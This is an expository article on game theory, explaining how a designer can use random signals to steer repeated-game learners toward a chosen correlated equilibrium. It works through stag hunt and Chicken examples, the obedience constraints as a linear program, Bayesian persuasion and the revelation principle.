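# Steering Learners to a Chosen Equilibrium with Random Signals

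## Why do learners in a repeated game need signals at all?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people, firms or programs decide at the same time. Many of these decisions are repeated, and the players adjust as they learn. For example, commuters change route after a jam, and pricing software changes its prices after a slow week. Such learners often drift to an equilibrium, a pattern of play that no single player gains by leaving. But a game can have several equilibria, some worse for everybody, and ordinary learning does not reliably find the best one. A *designer*, who sets the rules of communication around the game, can try to help by drawing a random message for each player before every round, with probabilities that the players know. A traffic light does roughly this at a crossing. *Steering* means influencing learners while they learn, through such messages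 and sometimes small payments, so that their play converges to a chosen target.

### Two games with several equilibria

A game in *normal form* consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. All players choose at the same time. Player $i$'s payoff from the combination $a$ is $u_i(a)$, and $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except $i$. *Welfare* is the sum of the players' payoffs.

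A player can settle on one action (a pure strategy) or choose among actions at random (a mixed strategy). In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody can expect to earn more by changing alone. This definition assumes that players randomize privately and independently, so that one player's draw carries no information about another's, and random signals relax that assumption.

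Two small games serve as examples from here on. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters each go after either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.6 |
| Hare | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Both hunting Stag is a Nash equilibrium, with welfare 2. Both hunting Hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to Stag alone gets nothing, but its welfare is only 1.2. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts Stag with probability 0.6, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.6, the same as when both hunt Hare.

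In *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can Yield or Dare. The payoffs come from an example in Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each pure equilibrium one driver Yields and the other Dares, for a welfare of 9. In the mixed equilibrium each driver Yields with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 4⅔, so welfare is 9⅓, even though both drivers Dare in one round out of nine and get nothing. If both always Yielded, welfare would be 12, but either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by Daring, so this is not an equilibrium.

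### How learners settle on the worse equilibrium

Suppose the two hunters play repeatedly, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. A hunter who expects the other to choose Stag with probability $q$ has an expected payoff of $q$ from Stag and 0.6 from Hare, so Stag is a best reply only if $q$ is at least 0.6. A hunter who thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to choose Stag should still choose Hare.

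A small difference in past experience can make this go wrong. Suppose each hunter estimates $q$ from experience and plays the best reply to that estimate. Each has met ten partners before. Seven of the first hunter's partners hunted Stag, but only five of the second's did, so the first hunter starts with Stag and the second with Hare. After two rounds, both have seen Stag seven times in twelve, which is just under 0.6. Both therefore hunt Hare from the third round on, and each further round lowers their estimates of $q$.

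Simulations with other learning rules show similar results. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied policy-gradient learners, which shift their probabilities step by step in whatever direction raises their own payoff. In a stag hunt, only 27% of an even grid of 441 starting points led to cooperation. Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games*, used a stag hunt with graded commitments and unequal stakes, where 36 of 81 starting points led to Stag and 45 to Hare. These shares depend on each game's payoffs, and they would match real frequencies only if learners' starting points were spread evenly over the grid. But the simulations do show that the starting point decides the outcome, and that more starting points can lead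 to the worse equilibrium than to the better one.

Occasional mistakes need not help either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a stag hunt that pays 4 each for a joint stag, 3 for a hare and 1 for hunting the stag alone, with learners who now and then err. As the errors become rarer, play concentrates entirely on Hare because Hare is *risk-dominant*, meaning that a player loses more by being the only one to leave the Hare equilibrium (2) than the Stag equilibrium (1). The corresponding losses in the earlier stag hunt are 0.6 and 0.4, so Hare is risk-dominant there too.

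One fix is to change the learning rule. Mahesh and colleagues rescaled the players' steps so that Hare no longer attracted them, and play then reached Stag from all 81 starting points. Shcherbinin and colleagues had each learner account for how its play affects the other's learning, which raised the cooperative share from 27% to 42.6%. But both methods require control over how the players learn, and rescaling also requires knowing the equilibria in advance. A designer dealing with people or other people's software usually lacks that control, but can still change what the players see before they act.

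Chicken poses another difficulty because its two pure equilibria are mirror images. Mahesh and colleagues proved that if an update rule has no built-in preference between the players' roles, either both mirror-image equilibria attract nearby learners or neither does. They tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two such equilibria, in each of which one player cooperates more and the other earns more. They ran ordinary gradient learning from 120 starting points, arranged in mirrored pairs, and 60 runs reached each equilibrium. Learners therefore need something to break the tie, such as a coin toss that both players see.

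### Regret

Gradient steps and best replies to past frequencies are two learning rules among many, and a designer seldom knows which one a player uses. *Regret* makes it possible to reason about a large class of rules at once. If $a^t$ is the combination of actions in round $t$, player $i$'s average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_k \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(k,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\right],$$

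which is how much more per round the player would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. A *no-regret learner* is a player whose average regret tends to zero, or below it, as the rounds go by.

Vanishing average regret is a modest requirement, because a player can achieve it whatever the other players do. Hannan showed this in 1957, as Hart and Mas-Colell recount in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Roth (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria*, shows that one standard algorithm with $k$ actions has average regret of at most $2\sqrt{\log k/T}$ after $T$ rounds. For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.017 after 10,000 rounds.

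The definition of regret holds the other players' actions fixed, which is a big simplification. Suppose two hunters have both hunted Hare for a thousand rounds. Since neither one's partner ever hunted Stag, switching to Stag would have earned either hunter 0 per round instead of 0.6, so both have zero regret. By this standard both have learned perfectly, but they still lose 0.8 of welfare in every round.

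*Swap regret* is stricter. It allows the player to replace each action separately: Stag wherever the player chose Hare, for example, with everything else left alone. Hart and Mas-Colell work with pairs of actions, and measure the regret for having played $j$ instead of $k$ as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,a^t_i=j}\left[u_i(k,a^t_{-i})-u_i(j,a^t_{-i})\right].$$

With finitely many actions, swap regret vanishes exactly when none of these pairwise regrets stays positive. An example from Roth shows how swap regret differs from ordinary regret. Two players have actions A, B and C. They earn 1 each if both play A or both play B, lose 1 each if one plays A and the other B, get 0 if exactly one plays C, and lose 1.1 each if both play C. If they cycle through both-A, both-B and both-C, each averages 0.3 per round. The best fixed action would have averaged 0, so neither has ordinary regret. But both have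 swap regret, because either player could have earned 0 instead of −1.1 by switching to A in the rounds where both played C.

*Per-signal regret* groups the rounds by the signal the player saw and compares the player's payoff in each group with what the best single action would have earned there. Suppose a light in Chicken shows one driver Go and the other Stop, at even odds. One driver follows it, Daring on Go and Yielding on Stop. The other ignores it and always Yields, earning 6 on Go and 2 on Stop, an average of 4. Always Daring would have averaged 3.5, so this driver has no ordinary regret. The driver does have per-signal regret, because Daring on Go would have earned 7 instead of 6. A learner who keeps only ordinary regret low can therefore ignore a useful signal forever. *Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021) develops a closely related measure, contextual regret,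 for repeated games in which players receive side information every round.

### Convergence to a set

If every player's regret vanishes, what happens to play as a whole? The answer concerns the record of play and not any single round. Let $z_T(a)$ be the share of the first $T$ rounds in which the players chose the combination $a$. The regret sum depends only on how often each combination occurred, so the rounds can be regrouped:

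$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(k,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\right]=\sum_a z_T(a)\left[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\right].$$

If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ for every player and every fixed action $k$. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of play for which the right-hand side is never positive, so no player could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. Thus $z_T$ satisfies the definition up to an error of $\varepsilon$, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

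The same regrouping works when the sum runs only over rounds in which player $i$ chose some action $j$, so vanishing swap regret brings average play to the smaller set of *correlated equilibria*. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of recommended actions in which no player gains by disobeying a recommendation when the others obey theirs. Hart and Mas-Colell also prove that average play approaches this set only if all the pairwise regrets vanish. They give a simple rule, regret matching, that brings average play to the set. Under this rule, a player repeats the last action or switches to another with probability proportional to the regret for not having played it. Barakat (2025) states both results in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, using the names external regret for the ordinary kind and internal regret for the pairwise kind.

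Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, had earlier reached correlated equilibrium in a different way. Their players forecast one another's actions and play a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that when an action is forecast at 30%, it occurs in about 30% of those rounds. Foster and Vohra also showed that in almost every game, any correlated equilibrium can be the limit of play under some calibrated forecasts.

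This is discouraging for someone who wants a particular equilibrium. With more rounds, average play gets closer to a set of equilibria and stays close, but the theorems don't determine where in the set it ends up, and Hart and Mas-Colell warn that it need not settle on any single point. The set can also be wide. In the stag hunt, it contains Stag forever, Hare forever and every mixture of the two, with welfare anywhere from 1.2 to 2. The hunters would get 1.2 if they never learned anything and always hunted hares.

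### Public and private signals

A *signal* is a message that a player sees before acting and that does not itself change any payoff. A signal that names an action to play is a *recommendation*. The *signalling rule* gives the probability of each combination of signals, and may depend on past play or on a hidden fact that the designer knows.

Roth illustrates the use of signals with two drivers at a crossing. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, each loses 100. In either pure equilibrium, one driver never gets to go. In the mixed equilibrium, each stops with probability 100/101, both expect a payoff of zero, and they crash about once in ten thousand encounters. A light that shows Go to one driver and Stop to the other, each way half the time, does better because one driver always goes and they never crash. In the model, the light needs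 no enforcement, because a driver who sees Stop knows that the other sees Go, and stopping is then the best reply. The drivers cannot get the same result by randomizing independently, because if each goes half the time, both go in a quarter of encounters.

A *public* signal is one that all the players see. The traffic light is effectively public, because each driver can work out what the other sees. After a public signal, all players know the same things about the draw, so the actions that follow each signal must form a Nash equilibrium if no player is to gain by deviating. Public signals can therefore only select a Nash equilibrium or randomize among several. That is enough for the stag hunt, where the target is itself a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, a public coin toss between the two pure equilibria is fair, giving each driver 4.5 on average, but welfare is still 9.

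With *private* signals, where each player sees only their own, the designer can do better. Aumann gives an example for this version of Chicken. The designer draws one of three cards at random, marked Yield–Yield, Yield–Dare and Dare–Yield, and shows each driver only their own half. If both obey, each expects a payoff of 5, and welfare is 10, above every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of them. A driver who sees Yield cannot tell whether the other saw Yield or Dare, and at even odds Yielding gives an average payoff of 4, against 3.5 for Daring. The secrecy is essential, because a driver who could see the whole card would Dare on seeing Yield–Yield, for a payoff of 7. Inequalities like 4 ≥ 3.5, called *obedience constraints*, determine which signalling rules are valid.

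Learners can coordinate to some extent without a designer. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players who watch the same history already share a coordinating device, and two drivers who take turns will match the coin toss on average. But Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, observe that such cycles correlate play only on average. In any one round, learners who randomize separately still choose independently, and an opponent who spots the cycle can exploit it. To play a correlated distribution within each round, the players need a shared random signal.

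### Three levers

Learners can easily ignore a signal that changes no payoff. If both hunters hunt Hare whatever they see, each has zero per-signal regret, so even learners who keep track of every signal may keep doing so. Whether a designer can change this with signals alone depends on how the learners respond to them. Payments give the designer more influence. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) combines recommendations with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero, and assumes only that the players have vanishing regret. Learners can also use signals among themselves to settle on a joint strategy. In Borowski and colleagues' scheme, all the learners see the same random number each round, and each finds out by trial and error which action to play for which numbers, without knowing anyone else's payoffs.

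## Which signalling probabilities are valid?

A signalling rule is a table that gives a probability for each combination of signals. The table is invalid if no random draw could produce those probabilities, or if one could but some player would gain by ignoring the result. This section starts with the first problem because it does not depend on the players' payoffs.

### Numbers that fit a single draw

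Without a hidden state, the signal probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. If the rule depends on a hidden state, such as whether the road is icy, this must hold separately for each state. For example, if a designer shows Go with probability 0.9 on a dry road and 0.4 on an icy one, Stop must have probability 0.1 on the dry road and 0.6 on the icy one. The two Go probabilities need not add up to one, because they belong to different draws. Likewise, if the rule depends on past play, the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one after every possible history.

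Signalling probabilities are valid only if they all fit one joint distribution over the players' signals, because all the signals in a round come from one draw. This is also true when the players generate the signals themselves. Probabilities chosen separately for each player, or each pair of players, may not meet this condition. Suppose a designer wants each of three drivers to see Go half the time, and every two of them to see opposite signals. A coin toss can achieve this for any two drivers, but no joint distribution can achieve it for all three, because there are only two signals and at least two of the drivers must see the same one.

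*Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2019) gives a larger example. In its model, $N$ agents start in one place and can move to another, as taxi drivers might move to a district where a concert is ending. Only the designer knows whether there are passengers there. Moving is costly, and each mover earns less as more agents move. A signalling rule picks a set of agents to send, so the full table has $2^N$ entries for each state, or 1,048,576 for 20 agents.

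An agent's payoff depends on how many others move, not on which ones, and Yang and colleagues use this to shrink the table. They also prove that the designer loses nothing by telling everyone to stay when there are no passengers, so they only need probabilities for when there are some. For that case, they define $p_{ik}$ as the probability that the designer tells exactly $k$ agents to move and agent $i$ is one of them. With 20 agents, there are only 400 of these numbers.

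The designer cannot choose them freely, however. Each time $k$ agents get the message to move, the event counts towards $p_{ik}$ for $k$ different agents, so the probability of sending exactly $k$ agents is

$$q_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{ik}.$$

These probabilities must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}q_k\le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{ik}\le q_k \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k.$$

The probability of sending nobody is one minus the first sum. The other inequality holds because the probability that an agent belongs to a group of $k$ cannot exceed the probability that such a group exists.

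Suppose there are three agents and the designer signals either two of them or none. The designer can't signal agent 1 with probability 0.5 and agents 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. Each pair contains two agents, so these probabilities imply that the designer signals a pair with probability 0.7/2 = 0.35, and agent 1 can't be in a pair more often than that. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 also imply 0.35, but they are possible because the designer can signal agents 1 and 2 together with probability 0.25 and each of the other two pairs with probability 0.05.

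Yang and colleagues prove that any numbers that pass both tests come from some joint distribution, and they show how to draw from it. The designer first draws the group size $k$, then removes agents one at a time until $k$ remain, with removal probabilities chosen so that each agent remains as often as intended. The same method works in other two-action games, as long as a player's payoff depends only on how many others take each action and the designer's objective has a similarly simple form.

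### Obedience as a set of linear inequalities

A rule can pass all of these tests and still fail because the players are free not to follow it. Aumann illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. A fair coin could decide who defects, and each player would then average 3, which is more than the 2 they get if both cooperate. But the player chosen to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too.

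To write the general condition, let $p(a)$ be the probability that the designer recommends the combination $a$, and let $p_i(a_i)$ be the total probability that player $i$ sees the recommendation $a_i$. A player who sees $a_i$ does not know what the others saw, but can work out that they saw $a_{-i}$ with probability $p(a_i,a_{-i})/p_i(a_i)$. If the others obey, then playing $a_i$ instead of some other action $b_i$ gains the player

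$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\frac{p(a_i,a_{-i})}{p_i(a_i)}\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\right]$$

on average. The smallest value of this expression over the alternatives $b_i$ is the *obedience margin*, the amount a player expects to lose by disobeying. At a margin of zero the player is indifferent, and at a negative margin the player should disobey.

The margin must not be negative for any recommendation that the designer ever makes. Multiplying by $p_i(a_i)$ does not change the sign, and gives the obedience constraints in their usual form:

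$$\sum_{a_{-i}}p(a_i,a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\right]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } i,\,a_i,\,b_i.$$

This step makes the problem easy to solve by removing the unknown probabilities from the denominators, which makes every constraint linear. Recommendations that the designer never makes impose no restriction, because their constraints become 0 ≥ 0.

Correlated equilibrium is older than the inequalities for recommendations, which the 1987 paper wrote out. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, had players base their actions on random events that they observed only in part. Forges and Ray (2024), in a fiftieth-anniversary review with the same title, go through one of the examples, which is Chicken with a third action added for each player. Chance picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether it was A, and the other learns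 only whether it was C. Each player Dares on learning that their own letter came up and Yields otherwise, for an average payoff of 5 each. Each pair of actions has the same probability as with the three cards, although nobody recommends anything.

Finding the best valid rule is now a *linear program*, which means maximizing a linear function subject to linear constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{p}\quad &\sum_{a}p(a)\sum_i u_i(a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & p(a)\ge 0 \text{ for all } a,\qquad \sum_a p(a)=1,\\ &\text{and the obedience constraints.}\end{aligned}$$

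If player $i$ has $m_i$ actions, the program has one variable for each combination of actions, or $M=\prod_i m_i$ variables in total. It has $\sum_i m_i(m_i-1)$ obedience constraints, one equation, and $M$ nonnegativity constraints. Chicken has four variables and four obedience constraints. A game with ten players and two actions each has 1,024 variables and 20 obedience constraints. With five actions each, it has 9,765,625 variables and 200 obedience constraints. The difficulty in large games is therefore the number of variables, since the number of obedience constraints stays modest.

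Because the constraints are linear, any mixture of two valid rules is also valid, so the valid rules form a convex set with flat sides. Nash equilibria don't generally form a convex set, because they also require players to randomize independently, and that condition is not linear. At least one valid rule always exists, since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium satisfies the obedience constraints. There is always a best rule at a corner of the set, where several constraints hold with equality, which is why a welfare-maximizing rule often leaves some player indifferent.

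The set of valid probabilities can be very small. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the only valid rule is to always recommend that both defect.

*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule an approximate correlated equilibrium if no obedience constraint fails by more than some small $\varepsilon$. It uses the constraints in their multiplied form, so the size of a violation depends on how often the recommendation comes up. If a player could gain 1 by disobeying a recommendation made in one round out of a hundred, the constraint fails by only 0.01, even though the player has a strong reason to ignore that recommendation when it comes.

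### Chicken, solved in full

In Chicken the designer chooses four probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of recommending Yield to both drivers, $\beta$ of telling only the column driver to Dare, $\gamma$ of telling only the row driver to Dare, and $\delta$ of telling both to Dare. Consider a row driver who sees Yield. If the other driver Yields too, obeying costs 1, because the payoff is 6 instead of 7. If the other Dares, obeying gains 2, because the payoff is 2 instead of 0. The constraint is therefore $-\alpha+2\beta\ge 0$. The same reasoning for each driver and each recommendation gives

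$$\alpha\le 2\beta,\qquad \alpha\le 2\gamma,\qquad \beta\ge 2\delta,\qquad \gamma\ge 2\delta.$$

Welfare is 12 if both Yield, 9 if exactly one Dares and 0 if both Dare. Since the four probabilities add up to one, expected welfare is

$$12\alpha+9(\beta+\gamma)=9+3\alpha-9\delta.$$

The designer thus wants $\alpha$ as large as possible and $\delta$ as small as possible. Adding the first two constraints and dividing by two gives $\alpha\le\beta+\gamma=1-\alpha-\delta$, so $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\delta)/2$. Substituting this into the welfare formula shows that welfare is at most $10.5(1-\delta)$. The maximum is therefore 10.5, reached only when $\delta=0$ and $\alpha=1/2$. The first two constraints then require $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to be at least 1/4 each, and they sum to 1/2, so both equal 1/4 and the optimal rule is unique.

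Most of the interesting rules belong to one family: recommend Yield to both with probability $\alpha$, and each one-sided combination with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. Welfare is then $9+3\alpha$. A driver who sees Dare knows that the other saw Yield, so obeying is worth 1 more than disobeying. For a driver who sees Yield, the chance that the other also saw Yield is $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and the obedience margin works out at

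$$\frac{2-4\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which is positive below $\alpha=1/2$ and negative above it. The table compares these rules with the Nash equilibria.

| Rule | Both Yield | One Dares | Both Dare | Welfare | Margin after Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pure equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Coin toss between them ($\alpha=0$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 9⅓ | 0 |
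| Three cards ($\alpha=1/3$) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Best valid rule ($\alpha=1/2$) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Always Yield ($\alpha=1$) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | −1 |

The last rule is a proper probability distribution, but it is not valid because each driver would gain 1 by Daring. The best valid rule removes this incentive but lowers the total payoff from 12 to 10.5. Under that rule, a driver who sees Yield does equally well by obeying or Daring, whereas with the three cards obeying is slightly better, which allows for occasional errors by the other driver.

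In the mixed equilibrium, all four obedience constraints hold with equality, so a driver also has a margin of zero but earns much less. Both drivers Yield in 4/9 of rounds, compared with 1/3 with the three cards, but they also sometimes crash. Signals let the designer remove the crashes without making Yielding less attractive.

Forges and Ray give the solution for Chicken with other payoffs. Let a driver get $w$ in a crash, $x$ for Yielding to a driver who Dares, $y$ if both Yield and $z$ for Daring against a driver who Yields, where $w<x<y<z$. If two Yielding drivers get more in total than a one-sided pair, so that $2y>x+z$, the best rule gives each one-sided combination the probability

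$$\frac{z-y}{(x-w)+2(z-y)}.$$

With payoffs of 0, 2, 6 and 7, this is 1/(2 + 2) = 1/4, as before. As the temptation to Dare, $z-y$, grows, one driver has to Dare more often. As a crash gets worse, $x-w$ grows and the designer can recommend Yield to both more often. But private signals don't always improve on public ones. In one version of the game from the experimental literature, with payoffs of 2, 11, 14 and 17, the drivers get 28 in total whether one or both Yield, so a public coin toss does as well as any rule with private signals.

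### Why secrecy enlarges the set

Play after each public signal must be a Nash equilibrium, so public signals can achieve only averages of Nash equilibria, weighted by how often each signal comes up. Aumann notes that every such average is a correlated equilibrium, because each Nash equilibrium satisfies the linear constraints and so does any mixture of them.

With a public signal, obeying must be in each player's interest after every announcement. With private signals, obeying only has to be in a player's interest on average across the situations that player can't tell apart. In the three-card rule, a driver told to Yield doesn't know whether the other driver was told to Dare or Yield, so the gain of 2 from obeying when the other Dares makes up for the loss of 1 when both Yield.

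Averaging Chicken's Nash equilibria gives welfare of at most 9⅓, which the designer can get by sending no signals and letting the drivers play the mixed equilibrium. Raising welfare from 9⅓ to 10.5 depends on keeping each driver's recommendation secret from the other, which can be hard. Yang and colleagues point out that a designer who uses private signals assumes that players do not share what they were told, and that fairness may prevent a designer from giving people different information.

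### When the designer knows something the players do not

Suppose now that payoffs depend on a hidden state $\theta$. The players share a prior $\mu_0(\theta)$, and the designer sees the state before sending signals. The rule $\pi(a\mid\theta)$ gives the probability of recommending $a$ in state $\theta$. A player who receives a recommendation has to average over both the state and what the others saw, so the obedience constraints become

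$$\sum_{\theta}\mu_0(\theta)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_i,a_{-i}\mid\theta)\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(b_i,a_{-i},\theta)\right]\ge 0.$$

The linear program now has $M$ variables for each state, and one equation per state to make that state's probabilities add up to one. The number of obedience constraints stays the same, because the players still see only their own recommendations. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris call the rules that satisfy these constraints Bayes correlated equilibria.

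For a single player, or for a public signal, there is a second way to describe a rule, by the beliefs it leads to. Let $\tau_s$ be the overall probability of signal $s$. By Bayes' rule, a player who sees $s$ arrives at the posterior belief

$$\mu_s(\theta)=\frac{\pi(s\mid\theta)\,\mu_0(\theta)}{\tau_s}.$$

Multiplying by $\tau_s$ and adding over all the signals gives

$$\sum_s\tau_s\,\mu_s(\theta)=\mu_0(\theta),$$

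because the probabilities $\pi(s\mid\theta)$ add up to one in each state. The posteriors must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a set of posteriors and weights with this property *Bayes plausible*.

The converse is more useful to a designer. Given any posteriors and weights that average to the prior, there is a signalling rule that produces them. This is the *splitting lemma*, which Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, trace to Blackwell in 1951 and to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games. The proof is a formula for the rule:

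$$\pi(s\mid\theta)=\frac{\tau_s\,\mu_s(\theta)}{\mu_0(\theta)}.$$

None of these numbers is negative, and for each state they add up to $\mu_0(\theta)/\mu_0(\theta)=1$. A designer can therefore choose the beliefs first and then calculate the probabilities from them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability after seeing the evidence is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. The best investigation for the prosecutor has two possible results, one that raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5 and one that lowers it to 0. These must average to the prior of 0.3, so the result pointing to guilt must have an overall probability of 0.6. By the formula, its probability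 is 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1 if the defendant is guilty, and 0.6 × 0.5/0.7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. As with the best rule in Chicken, the signal leaves its recipient exactly indifferent, here between convicting and acquitting when the result points to guilt.

The same calculation works for a public signal in the stag hunt. Suppose there are stags in the forest only half the time. Two hunters who hunt Stag together each get 1 if there are stags and 0 if there aren't, while Hare still gives 0.6. If both hunters think there are stags with probability $q$, hunting Stag together gives each an expected payoff of $q$, so it is an equilibrium only if $q$ is at least 0.6. At the prior of 0.5 they both hunt Hare, and welfare is 1.2.

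A designer who knows whether there are stags could aim for posteriors of 0.8 and 0. The posterior of 0.8 must then occur with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. By the formula, the designer should announce Stag with probability 0.625 × 0.8/0.5 = 1 when there are stags and 0.625 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.25 when there are none. If the hunters follow the announcements, welfare is 0.625 × 1.6 + 0.375 × 1.2 = 1.45.

Announcing Stag in two thirds of the rounds without stags is also valid, because the hunters' posterior is then exactly 0.6. But hunting Stag is then worth no more to them than hunting Hare, so welfare falls back to 1.2. Always announcing the truth gives the highest welfare here, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6. Bayes plausibility permits all of these rules and doesn't rank them. It does rule out signals that all raise the hunters' belief that there are stags, such as a pair that leaves them at 0.6 and 0.8,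 because no weighted average of those is 0.5.

### Private beliefs that cannot coexist

With private signals, it is no longer enough for each player's posteriors to average to the prior. *Belief inducibility and informativeness* (Herings, Karos and Kerman, 2023) shows that this condition is still necessary, but that many combinations of beliefs satisfy it even though no signals can produce them.

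Suppose the prior probability of ice is 0.3. A designer wants one driver to believe 1/5 and the other 2/5, with the two beliefs swapped half the time. Each driver's beliefs average 0.3, as required. But whenever the first driver believes 1/5, the second believes 2/5. For both beliefs to be correct, there would have to be ice in 1/5 of those rounds and also in 2/5 of them, which is impossible. Arieli and colleagues use this pair of beliefs to illustrate Aumann's agreement theorem, by which people with a common prior can't hold different beliefs once those beliefs are common knowledge.

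They also turn this into an exact test for a hidden state with two possible values. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the road is icy. A trader buys one for 0.2 from the driver who believes the probability of ice is 1/5, and sells it for 0.4 to the driver who believes it is 2/5. Each driver considers the price fair, and the trader makes 0.2 whether or not the road is icy. If the drivers' beliefs were correct on average, the drivers would not lose money on average, so the trader could not profit. Arieli and colleagues prove that a combination of beliefs is possible exactly when no such trading scheme makes an expected profit.

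This limits how far a designer can drive beliefs apart. If the two states are equally likely, the covariance between two players' posteriors can't go below −1/32. It would be −1/4 if each player were always certain and the two always disagreed. Players can still disagree much more sharply in a single round. Herings and colleagues show that a combination of beliefs can occur with positive probability whenever there is at least one state that every player considers possible. For example, one player can be sure of ice while another thinks it extremely unlikely but not impossible.

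To check a whole set of private beliefs, Herings and colleagues look for a table of non-negative numbers that solves a system of linear equations. The table has a row for each state and a column for each combination of beliefs. As before, everything must fit one joint distribution. Describing the beliefs separately for each state helps. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) finds that these conditional distributions remain simple with several players, whereas the overall distribution becomes practically intractable.

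Even a possible set of beliefs about the state does not determine what the players will do. In an example from Herings and colleagues, two states are equally likely, and the first player sees one of two messages, neither of which is informative about the state. After one message, the second player knows the state, and after the other, the second player knows nothing about it. In the forest that has stags half the time, suppose the second hunter hunts Stag only when certain that there are stags. Then hunting Stag is worth 0.5 to the first hunter after one message and 0 after the other, although the first hunter thinks stags are equally likely in both cases. A designer who checks obedience therefore has to track what each player believes about the others' signals as well as about the state. The linear program does this because its variables are the joint probabilities of the state and the signals.

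## What does mechanism design say about recommending actions?

The calculation that gave the best rule for Chicken used only signals that name an action. A designer could also send other signals, such as colours or weather reports, and the players could send messages back. Recommendations are still enough, by a general result from *mechanism design*, the part of economics that studies how rules affect the behaviour of self-interested people. The result, called the *revelation principle*, is that if players can reach an outcome in equilibrium using any kind of messages, they can also reach it in an equilibrium where the designer only recommends actions and everyone obeys.

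### Why recommendations are enough

Suppose first that no player knows anything that the others don't. A designer draws a message $s_i$ for each player, with probability $P(s)$ for the whole combination, and player $i$ responds to $s_i$ by playing $a_i$ with probability $\sigma_i(a_i\mid s_i)$. If these responses form an equilibrium, the designer can replace the messages with recommendations. The designer draws the messages as before but does not send them, works out which action each player would have taken (randomizing on the player's behalf if necessary), and tells each player only that action. The probability of recommending the combination $a$ is then

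$$p(a)=\sum_s P(s)\prod_i \sigma_i(a_i\mid s_i).$$

If everyone obeys, each combination of actions comes up as often as before, so payoffs don't change. It remains to check that the players want to obey. In the original equilibrium, any action $a_i$ that player $i$ uses after seeing $s_i$ must do at least as well as any alternative $b_i$:

$$\sum_{s_{-i}}P(s)\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\right]\ge 0,$$

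where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the product of the other players' probabilities. Multiplying by $\sigma_i(a_i\mid s_i)$ and adding over all the messages $s_i$ gives the obedience constraint for correlated equilibrium. Obeying remains best because a recommendation tells a player less than the original message did, since several messages can lead to the same action. Disobeying could pay on average over those messages only if it paid after at least one of them, and in an equilibrium it never does.

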